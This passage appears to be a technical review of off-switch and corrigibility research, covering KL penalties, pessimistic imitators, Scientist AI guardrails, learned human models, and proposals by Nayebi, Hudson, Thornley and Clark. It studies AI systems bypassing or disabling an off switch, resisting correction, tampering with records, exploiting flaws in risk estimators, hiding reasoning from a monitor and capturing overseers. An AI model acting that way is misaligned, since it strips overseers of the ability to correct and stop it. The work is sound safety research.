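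The bound could help with a failure described earlier, in which a network learns to seek permission instead of the human's benefit. Bengio's group compares two theories, "harm has occurred" and "the records show that harm has occurred". Both fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the records, and with a small α the guardrail keeps both. If tampering is harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

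### Staying close to a learned imitator

Companies that train chat assistants usually apply a simpler kind of caution, which Coste and colleagues also used. They penalize the assistant for drifting from the original language model, which imitates human text. The penalty is the KL divergence of the assistant's policy from the original model's, which is very large if the assistant often does something the original model would almost never do. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail even if the people being imitated are perfectly safe.

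The proof assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose that something unprecedented happens, and call it E. For any level of reward v below the maximum, there is a policy that earns more than v and whose KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, is less than about

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ).

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x, U is the reward function, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The bound is low when the reward function and the event are both simple to describe.

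The imitator's training data contains no human responses to E, so it gives some probability to strange ones. Suppose it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to people doing some strange thing from then on. An agent that does this incurs a penalty of about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) only once, because the imitator updates on the agent's behavior and then predicts more of the same. More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

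Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a teacher and another played a student, and the teacher earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. The researchers limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The trained teachers used much of this allowance early on and then mostly said nothing, and the student gave empty replies. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time.

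A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to something the original model would do about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often, so the policy was probably further from human behaviour than from the imitator's. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Silence is a simple policy, but the experiment doesn't show that policies close to the maximum reward are simple because they are close to it, as the theory claims. Mixtral is also not an exact Bayesian.

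A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If two plausible models agree that she archives files, but only one predicts that she also deletes a file 30 per cent of the time, the imitator never deletes a file on its own.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
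| Archive | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Delete | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.3 |

An agent that must stay close to the average can delete the file, which adds 2.7 bits of KL divergence. If it must instead stay close to the pessimistic imitator, deleting the file makes the divergence infinite. With high probability, the true model of the person is among the plausible ones. The pessimistic imitator then gives no action a higher probability than she does, so any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is at least as close to her.

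The construction comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. They prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often, and that events which are very unlikely when the person acts stay unlikely when the imitator does. The second result requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A scammer who behaves differently when he knows he is dealing with a machine would violate that condition.

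Cohen and colleagues can't test the remedy on a language model because nobody knows how to approximate it efficiently. An ensemble might be a start, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

### A predictor with no goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general-purpose system for making such predictions, called Scientist AI. Its world model generates explanations of the data and weights each by how well it fits and how short it is. Its inference machine is a network that answers questions by approximating the average over all these explanations. The training objective has one best solution, the correct probability given the data. If the network reaches that solution, its answers cannot be selected for their effect on the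 world.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, from the research organisation where Bengio works on the design, blames today's problems on training assistants to please, because this gives them a stake in the consequences of their answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore require that training never reward a prediction for its effects after deployment. Their system has three stages:

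| Stage | Input | Output | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the data | Documents and measurements | Statements marked either as observed or as claimed by someone | A claim enters the data as a fact |
| Predict | A question and its context | The probability that an answer is true | Too little data or computation, or a goal that the network has learned |
| Release | The answer and its predicted risk | The answer, or no answer | The network underestimates the risk |

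The data stage exists because a network trained on raw text learns what people would write, which may differ from what is true. With this stage, if a document states that a chemical is harmless, the network learns only that somebody claimed so and must infer the chemical's safety from all the evidence. The 2026 paper sets requirements for this stage but gives no algorithm.

The release rule compares the log-odds of harm if the system answers with the log-odds if it stays silent. If the probability of harm is 0.1 per cent with silence and 1 per cent with the answer, the log-odds differ by about 2.3, so a system with a threshold of 2 withholds the answer. The same check can apply to actions proposed by another AI. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a version with a middle outcome, in which an action such as installing a software patch needs further verification or human approval. The decision goes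 to a human when the risk crosses a threshold set by the designer, without the system calculating that waiting is worth more.

The 2026 paper's safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause harm above a set level even behind the guardrail. This probability is small if dangerous predictors are rare among networks with a similar training loss and training does not steer towards them. The theorem covers goals that the predictor might acquire, but not ordinary mistakes or misuse. It measures harm by what the data would lead an ideal reasoner to expect, so it doesn't protect against hazards that the data doesn't reveal.

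### The problem moves into the parts

A critic can reply that Shah's objection still applies to the networks that supply the predictions. A predictor with its own goal could be accurate on everything engineers check and still underestimate the risk of actions that serve that goal.

Bengio's group responds that a catastrophe would require coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance. If the predictor must underestimate the risk on 20 separate questions, and it does so on one question in ten at random, the chance of all 20 errors is 1 in 10²⁰. This calculation assumes the errors are independent, but a network that had learned to hide harm would make all 20 for the same reason. The group replies that training without rewards for consequences does not favor learning to hide harm. That is a good reason to expect such networks to be rarer than under reinforcement learning, but the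 theorem assumes this rarity. The argument is also weaker for the group's 2025 short-term plan to fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail, because that model may already have picked up human drives from the text it learned to imitate.

Even a predictor with no goals makes errors, and a planner will tend to find them. Suppose a predictor wrongly approves one harmful action in every 1,000 actions. An agent that proposes a single action at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of picking one of these. If a planner considers 5,000 actions, there is a 99.3 per cent chance that the predictor wrongly approves at least one harmful action, and if harmful shortcuts earn high reward, the planner will choose one. The 2025 paper calls imaginary rewards of this kind "false treasures" and attributes them to overconfident world models. The 2024 paper lists ensuring that an agent hasn't learned to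 find loopholes in its risk estimator as an open problem.

The main defence is to act more cautiously the more the theories disagree. As with Coste and colleagues' ensembles of reward models, the worst-case rule protects against errors in some of the theories, but not against errors they all share.

A capable component may also do the planning itself. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with some goal would do and carrying out the answers. The whole system would then have a goal, even though the predictor has none. In designs where a language model drafts the actions, the model supplies most of the intelligence, and the readable program only chooses among the drafts. If no draft includes asking the user, the program can't add that option. A rule that lets the program refuse every draft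 therefore gives more protection than one that makes it pick the best draft.

These designs have advantages over training a network to act. People can check the outer rule line by line, which they can't do with a motive inside the weights. Developers can also test whether a predictor is calibrated, whereas they have no comparable record of right answers for testing a motive. But calibration tests work best for common, observable outcomes, and the guardrail matters most for harms that have never happened.

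Synthetic data can cover some of this gap. The world model can generate unusual situations, and the training objective measures how far the inference machine's answers are from the probabilities that the world model implies. Training can therefore include any question a designer can generate, and more computation improves accuracy without more real data. This weakens Shah's point that training constrains behaviour only on the training inputs, although any training run still covers a finite sample. The world model can also miss a good explanation. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for explanations to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, and suggest starting from all existing scientific theories so that the system at least doesn't overlook those.

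### What the explicit procedure costs

Exact versions of these designs take too much computation. Each decision requires a sum or a maximum over every theory that could explain the data, and Bengio's group considers the set of plausible theories much harder to approximate than the belief. The 2025 paper gives the example of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code. Calculating the best move from those rules is infeasible, and strong play takes a large network.

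These designs are also less capable than a single network trained to do the whole task. Pessimism rules out unfamiliar actions, including good ones, and a theory that fits all the data may still wrongly treat a harmless action as harmful. Cohen and colleagues expect that staying close to human behaviour would limit a superhuman system, and describe their aim as "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". The 2025 paper adds that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. A developer would then have to build and run two leading systems to get the work of one.

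Distillation saves computation by training a network to imitate the slow procedure. Scientist AI already does this for prediction. Its inference machine replaces the sum over explanations with a single pass through a network, so most of the computation takes place once, in training. This creates errors that more computation could remove. Bengio and colleagues call this computational uncertainty. They propose estimating the size of these errors, lowering the permitted risk where the estimate is large, and letting the system reason for longer about difficult questions.

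A developer who distils only the predictions still has the outer rule, but distilling the rule as well would save time. If the slow system checks an action against 1,000 explanations and each check takes a tenth of a second, every decision takes 100 seconds. A network trained on its past decisions might answer in a tenth of a second and almost always agree with it. AssistanceZero performed no worse in its tests when the researchers switched off its search, so ordinary performance may give a developer no reason to keep the slow part. Once she removes it, the belief and the decision rule exist only in what the network has learned, and Shah's objection applies in full.

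Comparing the two systems on a sample of decisions is a weak safeguard. Suppose the fast network disagrees with the slow procedure on one decision in 10,000, always by acting where the slow procedure would have refused. A test on 1,000 random decisions would find no disagreement about 90 per cent of the time. A developer could instead use the slow procedure for dangerous decisions and the fast network for the rest, but something has to recognise which decisions are dangerous. If a trained network does this, the explicit rule will not apply to the dangerous decisions that network wrongly classifies as safe.

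## Which parts can be learned while the off-switch guarantee survives

Distilling a slow, explicit system into one fast network replaces the whole calculation. A developer could instead keep most of the calculation and use training to supply only some of its inputs. The off-switch result has five inputs: the space of objectives, the prior, the human model, the belief update and the decision rule.

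In the one-round game, the space of objectives, the prior and the update affect the machine's choice only through P and N, the action's expected benefit and expected harm under the machine's belief. If the human never errs and asking her has no downside, waiting is worth P, and neither acting nor switching off is worth more to the machine. This holds for any P and N, so a network could estimate both badly and still have no reason to bypass her. At worst it would set N to zero, and waiting and acting would tie. If the designer made the machine wait whenever there was a tie, it would defer under every possible belief.

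That guarantee is fragile because, when acting and asking are otherwise equally good, any downside to asking makes acting the better choice, and so does any chance that the human will veto a good action by mistake. How wrong a learned belief can safely be therefore depends on how often the human makes mistakes.

### A human who sometimes presses the wrong button

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whatever U is. She lets a good action through with probability 1 − ε, which contributes (1 − ε)P, and a bad one with probability ε, which costs εN. Therefore

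value of waiting = (1 − ε)P − εN.

Acting at once is worth P − N, so waiting is better by (1 − ε)N − εP. It does at least as well as acting exactly when

N/P ≥ ε/(1 − ε).

By the same reasoning, waiting does at least as well as switching off when N/P is at most (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 0.05, waiting is the best option when N/P is between about 0.053 and 19.

In the running example, U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, so P = 9, N = 5 and N/P = 0.56. With ε = 0.05, waiting is worth 8.55 − 0.25 = 8.3 and acting is worth 4. The table shows what happens if a network supplies the belief and underestimates the probability of the −50 outcome, whose true value is 0.1.

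| Believed probability of −50 | Believed N/P | Machine's value for waiting | Machine's value for acting | Choice | True expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 8.30 | 4.00 | Wait | 8.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 9.26 | 8.80 | Wait | 8.3 |
| 0.005 | 0.025 | 9.44 | 9.70 | Act | 4.0 |

The network switches from waiting to acting when the probability it assigns to danger falls to about 1 per cent. It can understate the danger almost tenfold without losing any expected value, but a slightly larger error lowers the true expected value by 4.3. The guarantee thus depends on the tail of its belief, where the experiments on uncertainty signals suggest that networks are often overconfident.

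A more reliable human makes the network's errors matter less. If ε is 0.01, the machine waits as long as it assigns the bad case a probability of at least 0.2 per cent. Larger harms require more accurate estimates from the network, because they matter at much smaller probabilities. Suppose the bad outcome is −5,000 and has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, so that N is again 5. With ε = 0.05, the machine waits only if it assigns that outcome a probability above roughly 1 in 9,500. A calibration test would need many thousands of similar cases to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

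*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* gives separate probabilities to the human's two possible errors, blocking a good action (b) and allowing a bad one (m). Waiting is then worth (1 − b)P − mN, and it does at least as well as acting when (1 − m)N ≥ bP. The machine has a reason to bypass her only if she sometimes blocks good actions. If she never blocks a good action but approves nine bad ones in ten, waiting is worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, and the machine still prefers it to acting. It defers to her every time, but the harmful action nearly always goes ahead, which engineers would miss if they measured only how often the machine defers.

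Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the human as noisily rational, meaning that she errs mostly when little is at stake. With β = 0.2, she would block the +10 action 12 per cent of the time but allow the −50 action only about once in 22,000 times, so waiting would be worth 7.9. They also describe a case in which a machine should not defer. A car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether something is wrong.

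### Learned objectives and a learned prior

A learned list of objectives can fail even when the machine's uncertainty about θ is exactly right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a game in which a programmer can make a sign error. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the machine can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, the error makes the machine value the risky path at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty machine prefers the risky path whatever θ is, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice.

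Letting the human order a shutdown at a point on the risky path doesn't help, because the faulty machine expects a positive reward from carrying on. In 5 per cent of games, the sign error coincides with θ = 1 and the human loses 50. These losses lower the average by 2.5, and since no game is worth more than 2, the human would do better not to use the machine.

In the off-switch game, the sign error sets N to zero for every θ. The machine still updates correctly on her orders, but its model of what each θ implies is wrong. Carey adds that a wrong prior or discount rate could cause the same problem but doesn't work through those cases. The table above gives an example of a wrong prior.

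A programmer introduced the error in Carey's game, but training could introduce similar ones. A network that learns the reward function from human choices might rate a harmful outcome as good because no one in the data had to choose against it.

Some learned beliefs never set N exactly to zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) replaces the stated belief with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns from the human's past choices and gives each action's value as a bell curve instead of a single number. It concludes that a machine facing an imperfectly rational human leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

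That uncertainty may not be sufficient, because the bell curve also has to be wide enough. If it is centred on +10 with a standard deviation of 10, N is 0.83 and P is 10.83, so the machine waits for a human who errs up to about 7 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 4, N is only 0.008, and the machine acts even if the human errs only once in 1,000 times. So if the data narrows the curve too far, the machine can act without waiting for the human, much as it does when the bad outcome is missing from its list.

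### A learned model of the person at the switch

Errors in the human model can distort P and N before the game starts, as the belief ceiling shows. The model also supplies ε, the machine's estimate of how often the human will use the switch wrongly.

In the running example, a machine with the correct belief waits unless it estimates the human's error rate ε to be above 36 per cent, so a learned ε could be far too high without doing damage. If the machine instead gives the bad case a probability of 0.005, it bypasses her at any estimate above 2.5 per cent. Overconfidence about the action and distrust of the human therefore reinforce each other. Underestimating ε is usually safer, because the machine then waits too often and only loses some value.

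The way engineers collect data could lead a network to underestimate people's judgment. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose between options she can't rank will look irrational, because she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Annotators who compare chatbot replies usually have to pick one. If a network learned to treat their reversals as random choices, its ε would be ½, and it would have no more reason to wait than if a coin flip operated the switch.

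A perfect human model is not enough to preserve the off-switch guarantee if the machine knows things the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows U. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The code is compatible with either old or new computers, and only the assistant knows which. Only the user knows whether her computer is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

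| | Code for old computers | Code for new computers |
|---|---|---|
| User has an old computer | +3 | −5 |
| User has a new computer | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to approve only when she has a new computer, because approving earns an average of +2 with a new computer and −1 with an old one. The pair then earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They earn more, (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, if the assistant runs code for old computers without asking and waits only with code for new ones. This is the unique best pair of policies. The assistant bypasses the user even though she is perfectly rational, because she can learn something about the code from whether it asks.

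Garber and colleagues prove that, even when neither the human nor the machine sees the whole situation, some optimal pair of policies has the machine always wait if its information adds nothing to the human's or if it can tell her everything it has observed. In the example, if the machine told her everything, she would approve exactly the two good combinations, and she and the machine would earn 8/4 = 2.

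Partial remedies, such as giving the user more information or the pair more ways to communicate, can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the computer's software, showing the user the version number raises the pair's best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant then waits for her decision on only one kind of code instead of both. Adding a single message to a limited channel can turn an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. These results assume optimal play and a human who knows the assistant's policy, but Garber and colleagues find some of the same effects when she ignores what its waiting reveals.

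*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game machine never keeps running when a vigilant human would have asked it to stop. The proof's assumptions include that the machine knows what she has observed and that she never requests an unnecessary shutdown. A chat assistant doesn't see what is on the user's desk, so a network could fail to meet the first assumption no matter how well it models her choices.

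### Learned updating

In the off-switch game, the machine has nothing to calculate after the human presses the switch, because her decision takes effect directly. A network could therefore update its beliefs badly at that point without weakening the guarantee. The update matters when the human's "no" is only a message to a machine that keeps control, as with REVOIR.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that may mishear "yes" as "no" and the reverse. A misreading has the same effect as a mistake by the human. If she errs with probability ε and the machine misreads her with probability r, the final decision is wrong with probability

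ε(1 − r) + (1 − ε)r,

because two errors cancel. With both at 0.05, this is 0.095, and the believed probability of −50 at which the machine stops waiting rises from about 1 to about 2 per cent.

The margin can be much smaller than in the running example. Neth describes an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel, whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking the user first is worth 40.5. P is 40.5 and N is 0.5, so booking at once is the better choice if the combined error rate is above 1.2 per cent.

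Neth also questions the theorem about the value of free information, which assumes the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so an advanced machine should assign some probability to updating wrongly. Neth points out that any such probability, however small, creates some situation in which the agent should refuse free information.

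This shows that the exception exists, but not how common it is. Where P and N are both large, as in the running example, a small chance of a bad update doesn't come close to cancelling the benefit of asking. The problem is most likely where the machine is already confident, and a network's own confidence level doesn't show whether that confidence is justified.

### A learned decision rule

If a network learns to choose directly from the input, with no code to compare the three options, the guarantee weakens to a bound that depends on how well training went.

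For each training episode, measure the network's regret against the best option given its input, so that regret is never negative. Suppose that the average over training is η, and that in the cases that matter, waiting is better than both alternatives by at least δ. Every time the network bypasses the human in one of those cases, its regret is at least δ. Hence

η ≥ δ × (share of episodes in which it wrongly bypasses her),

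so that share is at most η/δ. If η is 0.1 and δ is 5, the gain from waiting in the original example, the network wrongly bypasses her in at most 2 per cent of episodes.

The bound does not restrict which episodes these are, so if one kind of request makes up 2 per cent of training, the network could bypass her on every request of that kind. The bound is also loose when δ is small. In the earlier case where the machine was 99 per cent confident, the gain from waiting was 0.5, and the same regret would allow bypassing in 20 per cent of episodes.

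The bound can extend slightly beyond training. If no kind of episode is more than k times as common in use as it was in training, the share is at most kη/δ, or 20 per cent when k is 10. For inputs that never appeared in training, k is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The bound also holds only for the people in the training games, so if a network learned from simulated users who never veto by mistake, it doesn't cover real users.

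Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, train such a rule. They leave a pretrained agent unchanged and add a learned policy that either acts on the agent's proposal or asks the human. At the same moment, the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it, and she can change the action only if the policy asks. In a grid world with lava, they deliberately limited her interventions to picking at random among the moves that avoided the lava. The two policies still learned to ask and oversee near the lava and to leave the agent alone elsewhere, with no safety violations.

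They also report fewer violations in a tool-use test, with risks such as giving smart-lock access to the wrong guests. Two language models with 30 billion weights played the agent and the human. The theory requires that whenever a player benefits from changing its own policy, a quantity shared by both players also rises. This holds when both receive the same reward. If asking also lowers the agent's reward, any added autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the human. The designer can set the rewards, but training still has to produce policies that follow them, and the human can't intervene when the agent acts without asking.

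The form of the decision rule matters even when people write it. Neth notes that some alternatives to maximizing expected value, which give special weight to bad outcomes or allow imprecise probabilities, can make an agent avoid information. Suppose a machine averages over U but judges each option by the worst plausible hypothesis about the human. It gives 95 per cent to the hypothesis that she is always right and 5 per cent to the hypothesis that she is always wrong, and counts both as plausible. Waiting is worth 9 under the first hypothesis and −5 under the second, while acting is worth 4 under both, so the machine acts even though waiting is worth 8.3 on average. If it took the worst case over U as well, it would switch itself off. The worst-case designs of Cohen and his colleagues avoid this problem partly because they hand control to a mentor by rule, without weighing what her advice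 is worth.

The table sets out the conditions for each part when the others are correct.

| Learned part | What still holds | Condition | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space of objectives | Waiting is at least as good as acting | The human never vetoes wrongly, or the space includes the harmful outcome | An omitted outcome or a wrong sign makes N zero |
| Prior | The machine waits if asking is free | Believed N/P is at least ε/(1 − ε) | The belief gives rare, serious harm too little probability |
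| Human model | The machine waits for a person it considers reliable | Its estimate of her error rate is not too high, and she knows or can learn what it knows | It mistakes hard choices for random ones, or has private information |
| Belief update | A veto that takes effect directly still works | If "no" is only a message, misreadings must be rare | The machine misreads the objection and carries on |
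| Decision rule | The network wrongly bypasses her in at most η/δ of training episodes | Inputs in use resemble those in training | It acts without asking on unfamiliar inputs |

### Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

Carey concludes from the sign error that an off switch should depend on one small, verified module, not on a correct prior and reward function, because it exists for cases in which everything else has gone wrong. If programmers hard-code the machine to obey shutdown orders, the human can tell it to take the safe path and shut it down if it takes the risky one. This strategy earns 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.

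The module needs no learning, but the rest of the machine can bypass it. In one version of the game, the faulty machine takes a route that avoids the point where the human can order it to shut down. A large reward for shutting down makes a working machine shut down too. A shutdown reward equal to what the machine would have received by continuing works if the detour yields slightly less reward than the direct path, and fails if it yields slightly more. A very small incentive therefore decides the outcome, as it does when waiting and acting are tied.

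In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) rewards deference directly. The machine's utility has five parts, in descending order of weight: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower part can outweigh a loss on a higher one. Suppose waiting earns +100 and acting earns −100 on the first part, and all the other parts together can change the total by at most 150. Waiting then scores higher whatever the machine believes about U. Nayebi proves that this holds for any pattern of private information and for humans who err, so it covers the cases in which Garber and colleagues found that a machine would act alone.

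The drawback is that the machine waits whenever it can, even over trivial matters. Waiting also protects people only if the human vetoes actions that look worse to her than doing nothing.

Nayebi also allows for learned parts. In the one-round game, the probability of a failure is at most a constant times the planner's error plus four times the model error. The model error is the largest gap between learned and true utility over every possible history, but training measures that gap only on the histories it samples, so Nayebi describes data coverage and generalization as the remaining problem. A designer can reduce this problem by computing the first part in code, since a program can tell whether the machine chose to wait. If the program also limits how much the learned parts can add, no error in them can make acting score higher than waiting. Whether the machine's announcement is true would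 still depend on what a network has learned.

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that already tries to maximize the human's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee. Hudson's method changes almost any goal into one that accepts shutdown and other corrections. The designer first gives the agent the option of refusing corrections without penalty, then rewards each action as soon as the agent chooses it. The reward is the value the action would have had if the agent had refused corrections, plus a small bonus for accepting them.

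Suppose that reaching a target is worth 10, that the direct path carries a 50 per cent chance of a shutdown request, and that pressing a button to prevent requests costs 1. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct path, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
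| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The original goal favours refusing shutdown, whereas the transformed goal favours taking the direct path and accepting it. The agent gains nothing from pressing the button to prevent shutdown because it already receives credit as though no shutdown would happen. The method doesn't discourage the agent from preventing corrections when doing so has no downside for it.

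The network still has to learn the transformed goal, and it could learn that goal wrongly or misgeneralize it, which are among the reasons Hudson gives for wanting corrections. If it learned this goal properly, developers could correct its other mistakes. In Hudson's grid worlds, agents trained the standard way resisted correction, while agents trained with the transformation accepted it. With language models, Hudson changed only the prompt, and the models disguised their reasoning much less often from a monitor that could have them shut down. The language-model result is evidence that a model can follow the goal when someone describes it, and weaker evidence that training would instil it.

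Another proposal removes the preference that makes an agent care about the off switch. Benavoli and colleagues summarise a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which says that an agent with ordinary preferences, if it discriminates well enough to be useful, will often prefer that the switch be pressed or that it not be, and will act accordingly. As Hudson describes Thornley's solution, the agent compares only histories of the same length. Suppose a long run is worth 10, a run that ends early is worth 5, and the agent can give up 1 unit of value in either case to make an early end less likely. Doing so would lower the long run to 9 and the short one to 4. Since the agent never compares long runs with short ones, it sees only losses and doesn't make the trade. Hudson objects that the rule can reduce performance and that it treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as a certainty.

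A network would have to learn to lack a preference, which is hard to learn from the usual training data because annotators must always pick a winner. The alternative from Benavoli and colleagues ranks a shutdown instruction above every task. This ranking is also hard to learn from such data, because whether the human prefers shutdown depends on which instruction she has just given. Programmers could write the ranking into an outer rule instead.

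*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats human override as a separate obstacle to the machine's goal. As in Omohundro's argument, an agent with a settled goal has a reason to avoid being stopped, even if the goal is kind. A goal of human welfare rules out killing people but not making their veto ineffective. The machine would count the harm to the few people who hold the veto, but that harm is tiny next to the welfare of everyone else. On Clark's assumptions, if 1,000 overseers act for 8 billion people, the machine does better by capturing them once this improves the achievement of its goal by more than about 1 part in 8 million. Clark concedes that the argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not its strength.

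The agent's incentive reverses if it is uncertain of its objective, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational enough, which are conditions the off-switch game already imposes. An agent with a settled goal might also value oversight if it expected people to catch mistakes in how it pursues that goal, but training would have to produce that expectation. Clark also suggests making the veto easy for the agent to accept and hard to evade. Developers can make evasion harder without changing the agent, for example by running the switch on separate hardware. This does not require the agent to have learned a particular goal, but it deters only an agent that recognises the difficulty and has no easier way around the switch.
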